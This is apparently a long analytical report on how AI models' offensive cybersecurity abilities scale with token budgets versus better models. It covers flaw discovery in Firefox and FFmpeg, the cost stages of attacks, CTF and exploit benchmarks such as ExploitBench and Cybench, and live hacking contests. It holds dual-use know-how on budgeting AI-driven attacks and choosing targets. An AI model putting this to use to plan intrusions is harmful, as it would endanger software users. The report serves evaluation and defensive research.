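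The Pillow scans look similar. Going from one scan to two added about 32 findings on average, and going from five to ten added about 35. These results come from one program and one method, but they suggest that repeated AI searches can also require doubling the effort for each equal gain.

A better tool raises the chance that each attempt finds a flaw. Böhme and Falk concluded that researchers should build smarter fuzzers instead of just adding machines, and Sanfilippo makes a similar argument about models. FFmpeg, a video-processing library, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. The search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit, so it is better evidence that models can find flaws than that they can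 carry out attacks.

### Why defenders may never finish

Even a finite supply of flaws can last a long time. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the supply is finite but says that "we’re nowhere near the saturation point", because each more capable model reveals flaws that earlier tools couldn't find. It notes that a decade of continuous automated analysis has never "finished" OpenSSL. Firefox had also looked well searched before Mythos Preview found more flaws in it.

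Firefox's later record doesn't show the supply of flaws running out. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reported 76 flaws at the end of September, nearly half of them critical. A month later, Firefox 159 included 167 security fixes for flaws found with the help of OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) credits one newer model with finding 81 flaws, which may be among those 167. We can't tell from these counts how much searching each one took or how many of the flaws were in new code, so they don't prove that the supply is large either.

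New code keeps adding flaws. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written software could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could become harder to find as fast as models get better at finding them. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found. Fixing flaws is already displacing other projects. The Firefox team spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

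Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the end, as they did with fuzzing, but they think attackers could have the advantage during the transition. If a much better model appears every few months, defenders may face a series of such transitions, each starting before they have finished fixing the bugs found with the last model.

### Results that would decide the question

Researchers could test these claims by having an older and a newer model search the same version of a large, well-defended program for flaws, with the same range of token budgets. They would have to confirm every reported flaw and also test the models on repaired code, to rule out lucky guesses.

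Sanfilippo would be wrong if the older model, given enough attempts, eventually found the same subtle flaws as the newer one. Heelan and Breunig would be wrong about that program if the older model stopped finding flaws at a budget many attackers could afford, while the newer model kept finding more for the same money.

Mozilla's claim needs a longer test, in which people fix every confirmed flaw in the frozen program before the next model searches it. If several generations of models each found as many serious flaws as the one before, Mozilla's hope of soon finding them all would look mistaken. If a much stronger model searched with a large budget and found almost nothing, few flaws would probably remain.

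## The view that the scarce work lies outside exploitation

Heelan and Sanfilippo disagree about whether more tokens or better models will produce more exploits. Other researchers expect that making exploits easier to produce will change less than either of them thinks, because exploitation is only part of an attacker's work. The attacker still has to choose a target worth attacking, avoid its defenders, find the machines that matter and turn access into money or intelligence. Attackers who already have more ways in than they can use gain little from another one.

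In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out that an intruder with a zero-day still lands on machines that the defender controls, where every further step can reveal the attack. Stealing data or holding a whole network to ransom takes many more steps than breaking in. He says most criminals have little need for AI because they can rent malware, phishing campaigns or access to a company that someone else has already broken into. They also don't depend on new flaws, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that attackers still use old weaknesses.

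Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, study cybercrime as a business. They call coding a "fairly marginal" skill and think that logistics, administration and business sense matter more. Many criminal businesses stay small because they have to do dull work, such as managing customers and cashing out, while police and internet companies try to stop them. AI agents might do some of this work. But when Hughes and his colleagues studied underground forums, using a collection of more than 100 million posts, they found almost no discussion of using agents for it. They would have expected guides or a market by then. Their evidence comes from low-level forums, so little can be concluded from it about intelligence services or professional gangs.

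Automation might not remove the limit. Hughes and his colleagues expect that highly automated gangs would soon compete for the same infected machines, servers and payment channels. In the two-way test, neither more people nor more computation would then raise total output much.

Hutchins's account complicates this view. People still do most of the work inside a victim's network, but he doesn't think it is especially hard. He says the routes through most networks are so similar that an ordinary script could probably follow them, and that ransomware gangs haven't written one because they already succeed often enough. If he is right, the amount of manual work in today's attacks doesn't show that skilled operators are scarce.

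### When a wrong move ends the search

Heelan's main reservation about his own forecast supports this view. An agent working inside a victim's network can't search offline, and one wrong move can end the operation. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he describes such work as "fundamentally not about trading tokens for search space coverage".

Suppose each action has a 1% chance of reaching the attacker's goal and a 2% chance of getting the agent evicted (both figures are invented). Offline, where nobody can evict it, the agent would have more than a 99% chance of succeeding within 500 actions. In the live network, its chance never rises above a third, however many tokens it uses, because eviction is twice as likely as success to come first. In general, the ceiling is *s*/(*s* + *d*), where *s* is the chance of success per action and *d* is the chance of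 eviction. Extra tokens can raise this ceiling only if the agent uses them to choose better actions. Otherwise, the attacker needs a better model or a better human operator.

This ceiling matters most to an attacker who wants one particular network. A spy who gets caught inside a ministry's network may never get back in, whereas a ransomware gang can move on to another company. At the same odds, a gang that attacked 300 companies would succeed at about 100 of them, so using more tokens would still bring it more victims, unless getting caught once exposed tools or servers that it uses in all its attacks.

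The chance of eviction also depends on how quickly defenders act. Hutchins says security software often raises an alarm, but the organisation can take days to contain the intruder. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. An agent can therefore make several mistakes and still finish its attack if the defender is slow.

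### Agents that run live systems

The early sign Heelan proposed was the sale of agents that do site reliability engineers' work unaided. Large companies have since started selling agents that do some of this work. Microsoft put its Azure SRE Agent on general sale in March. By then it had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, and by its count they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. In October, *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) announced an agent from the coding company Cognition that runs on general-purpose models from several developers. At one customer, AngelList, it handled half of all incidents from start to finish without help. Sellers choose which customers to present, so the typical share is probably lower.

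Test scores have also risen quickly. SREGym tests whether an agent can find the cause of a fault in a running system and repair it. On a short version with 17 faults, Rachleff and colleagues list a best result of 45% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Different agents ran the two models, so some of the gain may come from the surrounding software. Real systems are messier than these tests. Rachleff and colleagues found that agents still tend to stop at the first plausible cause, and they added a second agent to challenge the first one's reasoning. *SREGym* (2026) lists more varied noise and a wider range of faults among the improvements the tests still need.

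Most of these companies still want a person to approve risky actions. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a guide for customers, recommends human approval for incidents on production systems (ones customers rely on) and lets the agent act alone on test systems and routine checks. Honeycomb (2026) advertises agents that "act only within set limits". *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes in the middle of the night, then left the decision to an engineer. The agent can read production accounts but not change them, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), an account by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports that Claude reads logs well but still struggles to tell causes from correlations.

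Heelan's sign has therefore appeared in part. General-purpose models now handle some incidents alone, but their sellers don't yet trust them with everything. An attacker may accept more risk than these companies do, since an outage harms the victim, not the intruder. But unlike an intruder, a company's own agent is given passwords and documentation, and nobody is trying to remove it. Amazon's agent can also read freely without an intruder's risk of setting off an alarm. Strong sales would show that models can manage complicated live systems, but would be weaker evidence that they can hide in one. Even so, Heelan would find it odd if models could do this work but not the hacking tasks.

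### What each stage costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a way to work out how much cheap exploits would matter. They divide a cyberattack into seven stages, taken from the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The table gives the results for each stage from their survey of Google's security experts.

| Stage | The attacker's work | Average share of cost | Attacks where it took at least 10% |
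|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Preparing exploits and malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Getting them to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Using a vulnerability to get in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Securing a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Communicating with the captured machines | 6% | 3 |
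| Actions on objectives | Stealing, encrypting or destroying data | 18% | 5 |

Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI will let attackers carry out resource-intensive stages with few resources. They propose to track this with a "basket of cyber goods", similar to the basket of groceries and rents that statisticians price to measure inflation. After studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they chose seven common types of attack for the basket. For each type, they use those attempts and records of real breaches to identify the stages that take the most resources. They then test whether a model can do that work faster, more reliably, with less expertise or against more targets, and combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the resources an attack requires.

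Their first trial, in early 2025, gave 50 CTF tasks to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model far weaker than today's, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the tasks on staying hidden but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, possibly because hiding required fewer long sequences of exact commands. These results don't support the idea that stealth will be the last thing models learn, though a few puzzles can't show that hiding in a real network is easier than exploitation.

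An invented example shows why exploitation's share of the cost matters. A campaign costs $500,000, a fifth of it for exploitation, and the attacker has $5 million to spend.

| Change due to AI | Cost of one campaign | Campaigns for $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | 10 |
| Exploitation becomes free | $400,000 | 12.5 |
| Everything except exploitation costs half as much | $300,000 | 16.7 |
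| Exploitation is free and everything else costs half as much | $200,000 | 25 |

If exploitation accounts for a fifth of a campaign's cost, making it free saves only that fifth, while halving the cost of the other work would save two-fifths. In general, if exploitation is a share *e* of the cost, making it free lets the same budget pay for 1/(1 − *e*) times as many campaigns. The attacker will manage fewer than that if it runs out of skilled people before it runs out of money.

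The real estimates give exploits more weight than this example does. Weaponization and exploitation together make up 46% of the cost in the DeepMind survey, so if both were free, the same budget would pay for nearly twice as many attacks. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the thousandfold one that a fall in the price of exploits might suggest. The 46% figure is probably also too high for exploits alone, since weaponization includes writing other malicious software. The experts also worked from detailed descriptions of past attacks, so they didn't have to choose a victim, and none of the survey's seven stages covers laundering the money.

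### How attackers could adapt

The calculation assumes that attackers would keep using the same methods. Suppose the attacker in the example could also reach its goal by a second route that needs $450,000 of exploits but only $150,000 of other work. The attacker wouldn't choose this route at a total of $600,000. Once exploits are free, the route costs $150,000, and the attacker saves 70% instead of 20%. A survey of past attacks can't reveal such routes, because attackers avoided them when exploits were expensive.

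Cheap exploits can also change which victims are worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. If a little-known program has 2,000 users and each is worth $10 to a criminal (invented figures), attacking them all brings in $20,000. That doesn't cover a $30,000 exploit, but it leaves a $19,000 profit on a $1,000 one. This works only if collecting the $10 takes almost no labour. If a person had to spend an hour on each victim, the attack might not be worthwhile even with a free exploit.

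Carlini and Nasr's team expect models to do that labour too. They tested models on finding valuable secrets in half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its reports were correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, and just under 70% of its reports were correct. Running the models cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Without human help, a model also found personal secrets that a criminal could use for blackmail. An attacker with thousands of victims can tolerate errors in this work, because errors that ruin one attempt in ten reduce income by only a tenth. Heelan's reservation applies much less to such an attacker than to a spy with one target.

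The easiest way into a company may not involve an exploit. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes North Korean operatives who get into Western technology companies by being hired as remote workers. They use AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the programming for three or four jobs at once. This supports the view that exploits aren't the main obstacle, but it also shows AI doing the work that was supposed to remain scarce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues more generally that most stages of an attack used to need skilled people, so AI that replaces their labour could lead to far more attacks.

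Some evidence suggests that attackers are already using AI at later stages of an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. But over the year, use for identifying accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which suggests that unskilled attackers are no longer limited to a few simple methods. These figures describe what people asked the model to do, so they don't show how many intrusions succeeded or how many intruders the defenders removed.

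## Does success keep rising as more tokens are spent?

Heelan and Breunig expect attackers who spend more tokens to succeed more often. Sanfilippo expects the gains to stop once a model has tried every idea it can generate. These predictions are easiest to compare on CTF tasks, because the flag reliably shows whether an attempt worked and evaluators can repeat a task as often as they can afford. But such tests slightly favour Heelan and Breunig's prediction, because every CTF task has a solution, whereas a search for flaws may have nothing left to find.

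### Long attempts and fresh starts

An evaluator can spend tokens serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several separate ones. During a long attempt the agent keeps what it has learned, so it can correct mistakes and build on partial progress, but it can also stay stuck on a wrong idea for hours. A fresh start discards both the progress and the wrong idea. Long attempts also produce more text than a model can take in at once, so evaluators usually have the model replace the older text with a summary.

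McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off on five tests outside hacking by splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts. At the largest budgets, ten short attempts did better on average than one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, splitting raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are more like hacking, the share rose only from 66% to 72%, and splitting helped only when the total reached somewhere between five and ten million tokens. With fewer tokens, each attempt ended before the agent had got far enough.

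Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On a test of advanced mathematics, three of the newest did better with a single long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison on hacking tasks, so it remains unclear how an attacker should divide a token budget.

### The mathematics of repeated attempts

The formula for repeated searches also applies to CTF tasks. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 10%, that chance is 65% for ten attempts, 88% for 20 and 99.5% for 50. On average, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts, or ten in this case.

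Success on a single task therefore approaches certainty quickly, but success across a set of tasks rises much more slowly, because some tasks, like some of the flaws that fuzzers look for, are far harder than others. The table below shows an invented test with equal numbers of five kinds of task.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
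|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of all tasks solved** | **11%** | **29%** | **49%** | **68%** | **80%** |

Success rises logarithmically up to a thousand attempts, with each tenfold increase in attempts solving roughly another 19% of the tasks. It then levels off at 80%, because no number of attempts will solve a task where *p* is zero. An evaluator who stopped at a thousand attempts would have seen a steady rise and no sign that it was about to end.

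Real tests show the same slow rise. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt the same problems many times, and the share solved kept growing as the number of attempts increased more than a thousandfold. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. If every problem had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 58%. The model needed 250 because many of the problems were much harder than average.

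In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed how the mix of task difficulties determines how fast the success rate rises. Using data from small models on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts *k*, as the formula predicts. Across the whole set, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell more slowly, in proportion to *k*^−*b*, where *b* is a constant. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens only when the density of tasks whose chance of success per attempt, *p*, is near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1).

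If a test's tasks have values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model will on average leave 1/(*k* + 1) of them unsolved after *k* attempts at each, which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every task instead had a *p* of 50%, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten. The benefit of a large budget therefore depends almost entirely on how many very hard tasks there are, and the average score is a poor guide to that number.

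*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a similar curve from a mix of easy and difficult problems, but also shows that correlation between attempts can produce that shape. The second explanation is closer to Sanfilippo's description of a model that mostly repeats itself.

Evaluators seldom make enough attempts to distinguish a tiny *p* from zero. If an agent fails all five attempts at a task, *p* could still be as high as 45%, since five straight failures would then happen about one time in 20. It takes about 300 failures in a row to rule out a *p* above 1% with the same confidence. A few failures are therefore consistent with both Breunig's view that the model needs more attempts and Sanfilippo's view that the task needs a better model.

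### CTF tasks at 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to allow long attempts, because models soon lost track of their work and stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a selection of its private hacking tasks, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after passing 10 million tokens.

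In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the tokens, as expected mathematically when tasks vary in difficulty. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's hard tasks cost up to $20 per attempt, and a few cost nearly $100. AISI and Irregular warn that they made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. They also couldn't fully separate the contribution of the models from that of the software around them.

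McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's data on 71 CTF tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Mythos Preview, with five attempts per task. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, which is evidence against Sanfilippo's prediction, at least for CTF tasks at these budgets. But the remaining gains may be small for some models, because they counted a model as improving if a tenfold increase in tokens would raise its score by at least one percentage point.

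The same data also support part of Sanfilippo's argument. Newer models solved more of the CTF tasks than older ones and solved them more reliably, and both advantages were greatest on the hardest tasks. Newer models also used fewer output tokens. Every model did better with more tokens, but differences between the models remained.

AISI's mid-2026 study suggests why models keep solving new tasks as token budgets grow. For each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. In both sets, the tokens needed grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and one that takes ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many. A small budget runs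 out on the longest tasks first, and an evaluator may mistake the resulting failures for a lack of ability.

This relationship holds only for tasks that some model has solved, because a task that no model has solved has no cheapest successful run to include in the data. The relationship can therefore help an attacker estimate what a success would cost, but not whether success is possible. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend.

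AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An attacker with a particular target might therefore do better to try several models than to rely on the newest one.

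### Where extra tokens achieve little

On HealthBench, a test of medical advice in which a model grades answers against doctors' checklists, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tried had almost stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to ten million added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

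An experiment by McFadyen and colleagues supports this explanation. They let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. The CTF agents always had such feedback, as does an attacker who tests an exploit offline. But an intruder often lacks it when deciding which of a company's machines is worth entering.

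Good feedback isn't enough to keep success rising as more tokens are spent. SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, checks every answer automatically, yet raising the token limit from 16 million to 30 million increased the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Most unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Sanfilippo describes this repetition, and it fits Heelan's condition that a model must be good enough to choose a sensible next attempt after a failure.

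### Cost per success

Attackers care about cost as well as success rate. Irregular proposed using cost per success to judge whether an attack is worth paying for. As the token budget grows, this cost first falls and then rises. An invented example shows why. An attacker makes 100 attempts at $1 per million tokens, and each attempt ends when it succeeds or reaches its token limit. Two succeed after two million tokens each, 38 more after an average of six million, and another ten after an average of 30 million. The other 50 never succeed.

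| Token limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| 10 million | 40 | $832 | $21 |
| 50 million | 50 | $3,032 | $61 |

When the token limit is smallest, nearly all the money goes on attempts that end too soon, and when it is largest, most of the money goes on attempts that would never have worked. AISI and Irregular saw the same fall and rise in cost per success when they tested models on difficult tasks.

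The average also understates the cost of the last successes. In this example, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens costs another $2,200 and produces ten more successes, at $220 each. An attacker who doesn't care which targets are breached should stop at 10 million tokens and try other targets, but one who needs a particular target may have to keep paying, because new attempts could fail for the same reason as the earlier ones. Heavy spending on tokens therefore makes most sense for a spy agency with a fixed list of targets, if it can search offline.

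### Cybench and the ceiling

Cybench is a public collection of 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level contests. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 39 of them to measure the effect of a larger budget. Agents made three attempts at each task with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and the researchers used the records of those attempts to work out what would have happened with a limit of $0.80. Because both results come from the same attempts, luck can't explain the difference between them.

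With the higher limit, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 56% to 74%, and the rate for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, rose from 76% to 86%. GPT-5.5's rate rose only from 91.5% to 94%, because nearly all its successful attempts had cost less than $0.80. GPT-5.5 had only 8.5 points left to gain, so its small improvement is weak evidence that it makes poor use of tokens. A harder test might have shown a much larger effect.

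Kassianik and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved challenge, but they divided the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Dividing by all successful attempts instead gives about $0.39 per success. The same calculation for DeepSeek v4 Flash gives $0.34 with the lower limit and $0.48 with the higher one. The 12 extra successes at the higher limit cost about $1.54 each, more than four times the average at the lower limit, so this model had already passed the point where its average cost per success was lowest.

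Two other results show that spending more does not always help. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol at first refused 106, so a larger budget would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents investigate a recorded break-in from the defender's side. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the range of chance. In these investigations, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the important evidence. An intruder exploring an unfamiliar network might have the same problem.

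Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* shows that the new model solved more of Cybench with one attempt at each task than its predecessor did with ten. Muse Spark 1.0 solved 65.4% of the tasks with one attempt and 79.0% with ten, while version 1.1 solved 92.9% with one. If each further tenfold increase in attempts had added another 13.6 points, the older model would have needed about a hundred attempts per task to match the newer model's score with one. It might never have reached that score, because Meta found that the older model's score stopped rising at about 300,000 output tokens per attempt, while the newer model kept improving up to about a million.

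This fits both views. More attempts did help the older model, as Breunig would expect, but switching to a better model helped about as much as making a hundred times as many attempts. An attacker who could wait for the next model would save a lot of money, so Sanfilippo has good reason to stress early access.

The leading models solve nearly all of Cybench, so it can't show much more about them. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of a 35-task version on the first attempt, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of it. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative about its best models. Meta now uses it only to decide whether a model needs harder tests.

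Private tests are reaching the same point. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have saturated AISI's test suite. Irregular responded to this kind of progress in June with a new test that includes getting into a restricted network, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

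Another weakness of old public tasks is that their solutions are often online. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes CTFusion, a project in which agents solved 14.4% of an older public collection but only 6.3% of new tasks in live contests. When the researchers gave one agent web search, its score on the public collection nearly doubled, and they found 63 cases in the logs of it copying a flag. The best current agents score far higher, but the same problem could inflate any score on published tasks.

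### Live contests

Live contests avoid this problem because their tasks are new. Claude competed in several in the spring and summer of 2025. It solved 19 of 20 tasks in a contest between AI and human teams, but Anthropic reports that it solved none in PlaidCTF, a much harder contest, "despite numerous attempts". Anthropic says that at an event run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since then.

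By 2026, some agents could complete an entire contest. Shapira reports that a system from Veria Labs solved all 52 tasks at BSidesSF and finished first among 688 teams. It ran several models on each task at once, while a coordinating program passed useful discoveries between them. But 15 other teams also got the maximum score, so the contest was too easy to show whether the system was better than the strongest human teams.

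People still had the advantage in harder finals in July 2026, when an AI entrant finished 18th in the general division at Codegate, a leading international hacking contest in Seoul. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports the assessment that the AI still couldn't match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. That result is several months old, and a newer model might do much better.

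Some failures seem to come more from missing the right idea than from spending too few tokens. *Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs* (2026), which Shapira describes, tested several kinds of agent on 30 new web tasks. More elaborate agents were cheaper and more consistent, but the best designs each solved only 19 tasks and failed on many of the same kinds of flaw. The planner identified the right flaw in 23 tasks, but no design recognised it in the other seven. For those seven, *p* may have been close to zero, and if so a larger budget wouldn't have helped until a better model or a person supplied the missing idea.

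### Do tokens replace skill or add to it?

Contests in which people work with AI give some evidence about the role of skill. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on NeuroGrid, a November 2025 contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Teams with AI solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The only team to finish all 36 tasks was human, while the best AI team solved 32.

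The smaller advantage at the top is consistent with AI replacing skill, since AI would then help the least skilled teams most. But Shapira reports that skilled teams were better at noticing when an agent was stuck and redirecting it, while some weaker teams lost time following their agents into dead ends. Skill can therefore also make tokens more productive. Teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that chose it.

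The best teams still use AI agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, 17 of the top 25 used them, compared with 33 of the top 100. Pogorelec points out that this doesn't show that agents caused the high rankings. Fifteen teams solved every task, up from three the year before, but the tasks had also changed.

On CTF tasks that agents can already solve, neither skill nor computation seems to limit an attacker much. Sperisen and colleagues needed no real security knowledge to get their results, and an attempt usually costs a few dollars. Few public tests have used tasks hard enough, or budgets large enough, for computation to become the main limit.

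An experiment could vary both expertise and token budget. Researchers would write new tasks that are too hard for any current model to solve reliably, then give experts and novices the same agent with randomly assigned budgets of ten million to a billion tokens. If novices with large budgets matched experts with small ones, tokens would be replacing skill. If experts gained more from every increase in the budget, skill would still matter even with plenty of computation.

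The researchers should also let agents work alone on each unsolved task about 300 times, which would be enough to show whether *p* is above 1%. At $10 to $60 per attempt, that would cost $3,000 to $18,000 per task, which a government institute or an AI company could easily afford. As with the proposed search of a frozen program, the researchers could then check whether the next generation of models quickly solved the tasks that the old models had failed in all 300 attempts.

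## Does it work on real software, and at what cost?

Real software is harder to attack than a CTF task. A web browser has millions of lines of code, few of which matter to an attacker, and its makers have spent years adding defences. To find out whether agents can handle such programs, researchers have built tests from old flaws in real software, and several companies have used agents to search current software for new flaws.

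### Reproducing known flaws

The largest of the early tests, *CyberGym* (2025), uses 1,507 vulnerabilities that people had already found in 188 software projects. The agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The agent succeeds only if the input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, which rules out most crashes caused by other bugs.

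In mid-2025 the best agents reproduced about 20% of the flaws. By October 2026 the best score was over 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Little further improvement is possible. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects the true ceiling is below 95%.

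CyberGym measures a fairly early part of the work. Agents get a description that tells them what to look for, and turning a crash into an exploit takes much more effort. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor, also covers discovery, and agents have to find, trigger and patch 920 flaws from 139 projects. The original study also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days, so agents were already finding new flaws in real code when they could reproduce only a fifth of the known ones.

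### Building exploits for hard targets

Heelan's QuickJS experiment did not show whether agents could attack an engine as large and well defended as Chrome's. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested this on 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with V8's normal defences switched on. The agent received the patch for each flaw, so it didn't have to find the flaw. Automatic checks recorded how many of 16 steps it completed, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own. Completing all 16 is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab. Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 turns each.

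In May 2026, Mythos Preview completed every step for 18 of the 41 flaws. Eight publicly available models completed none under the same conditions, though most could crash the engine. A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average, so its 123 runs cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

GPT-5.5 did produce one full exploit when Lee and Brumley ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The 123 runs cost about $10 each, or around $1,200 in total. The cost per exploited flaw was therefore about the same as for Mythos Preview, but the most important difference for an attacker is that Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 only one.

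Lee and Brumley think the weaker models failed for lack of reasoning ability rather than budget, because their failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. That supports Sanfilippo's view, although a run can end early because the model gives up, and a fresh attempt might go better. Three failures on one flaw are weak evidence, since a model with a 63% chance of success per run would still fail all three about one time in 20. The totals are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in all 123 runs, so its average chance of success per run was probably below 2.4%. At $30 a run, each exploit would then cost at least $1,200 on average. The true figure could be far higher, or the model might never succeed.

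One of Mythos Preview's exploits bears on the objection that agents can only produce variations on documented techniques. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for that flaw, and they had dismissed it as too complex. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee's account that the model carried it out without any public information on the technique. This is a single case, but it is the kind that Ptacek's veteran researcher doubted.

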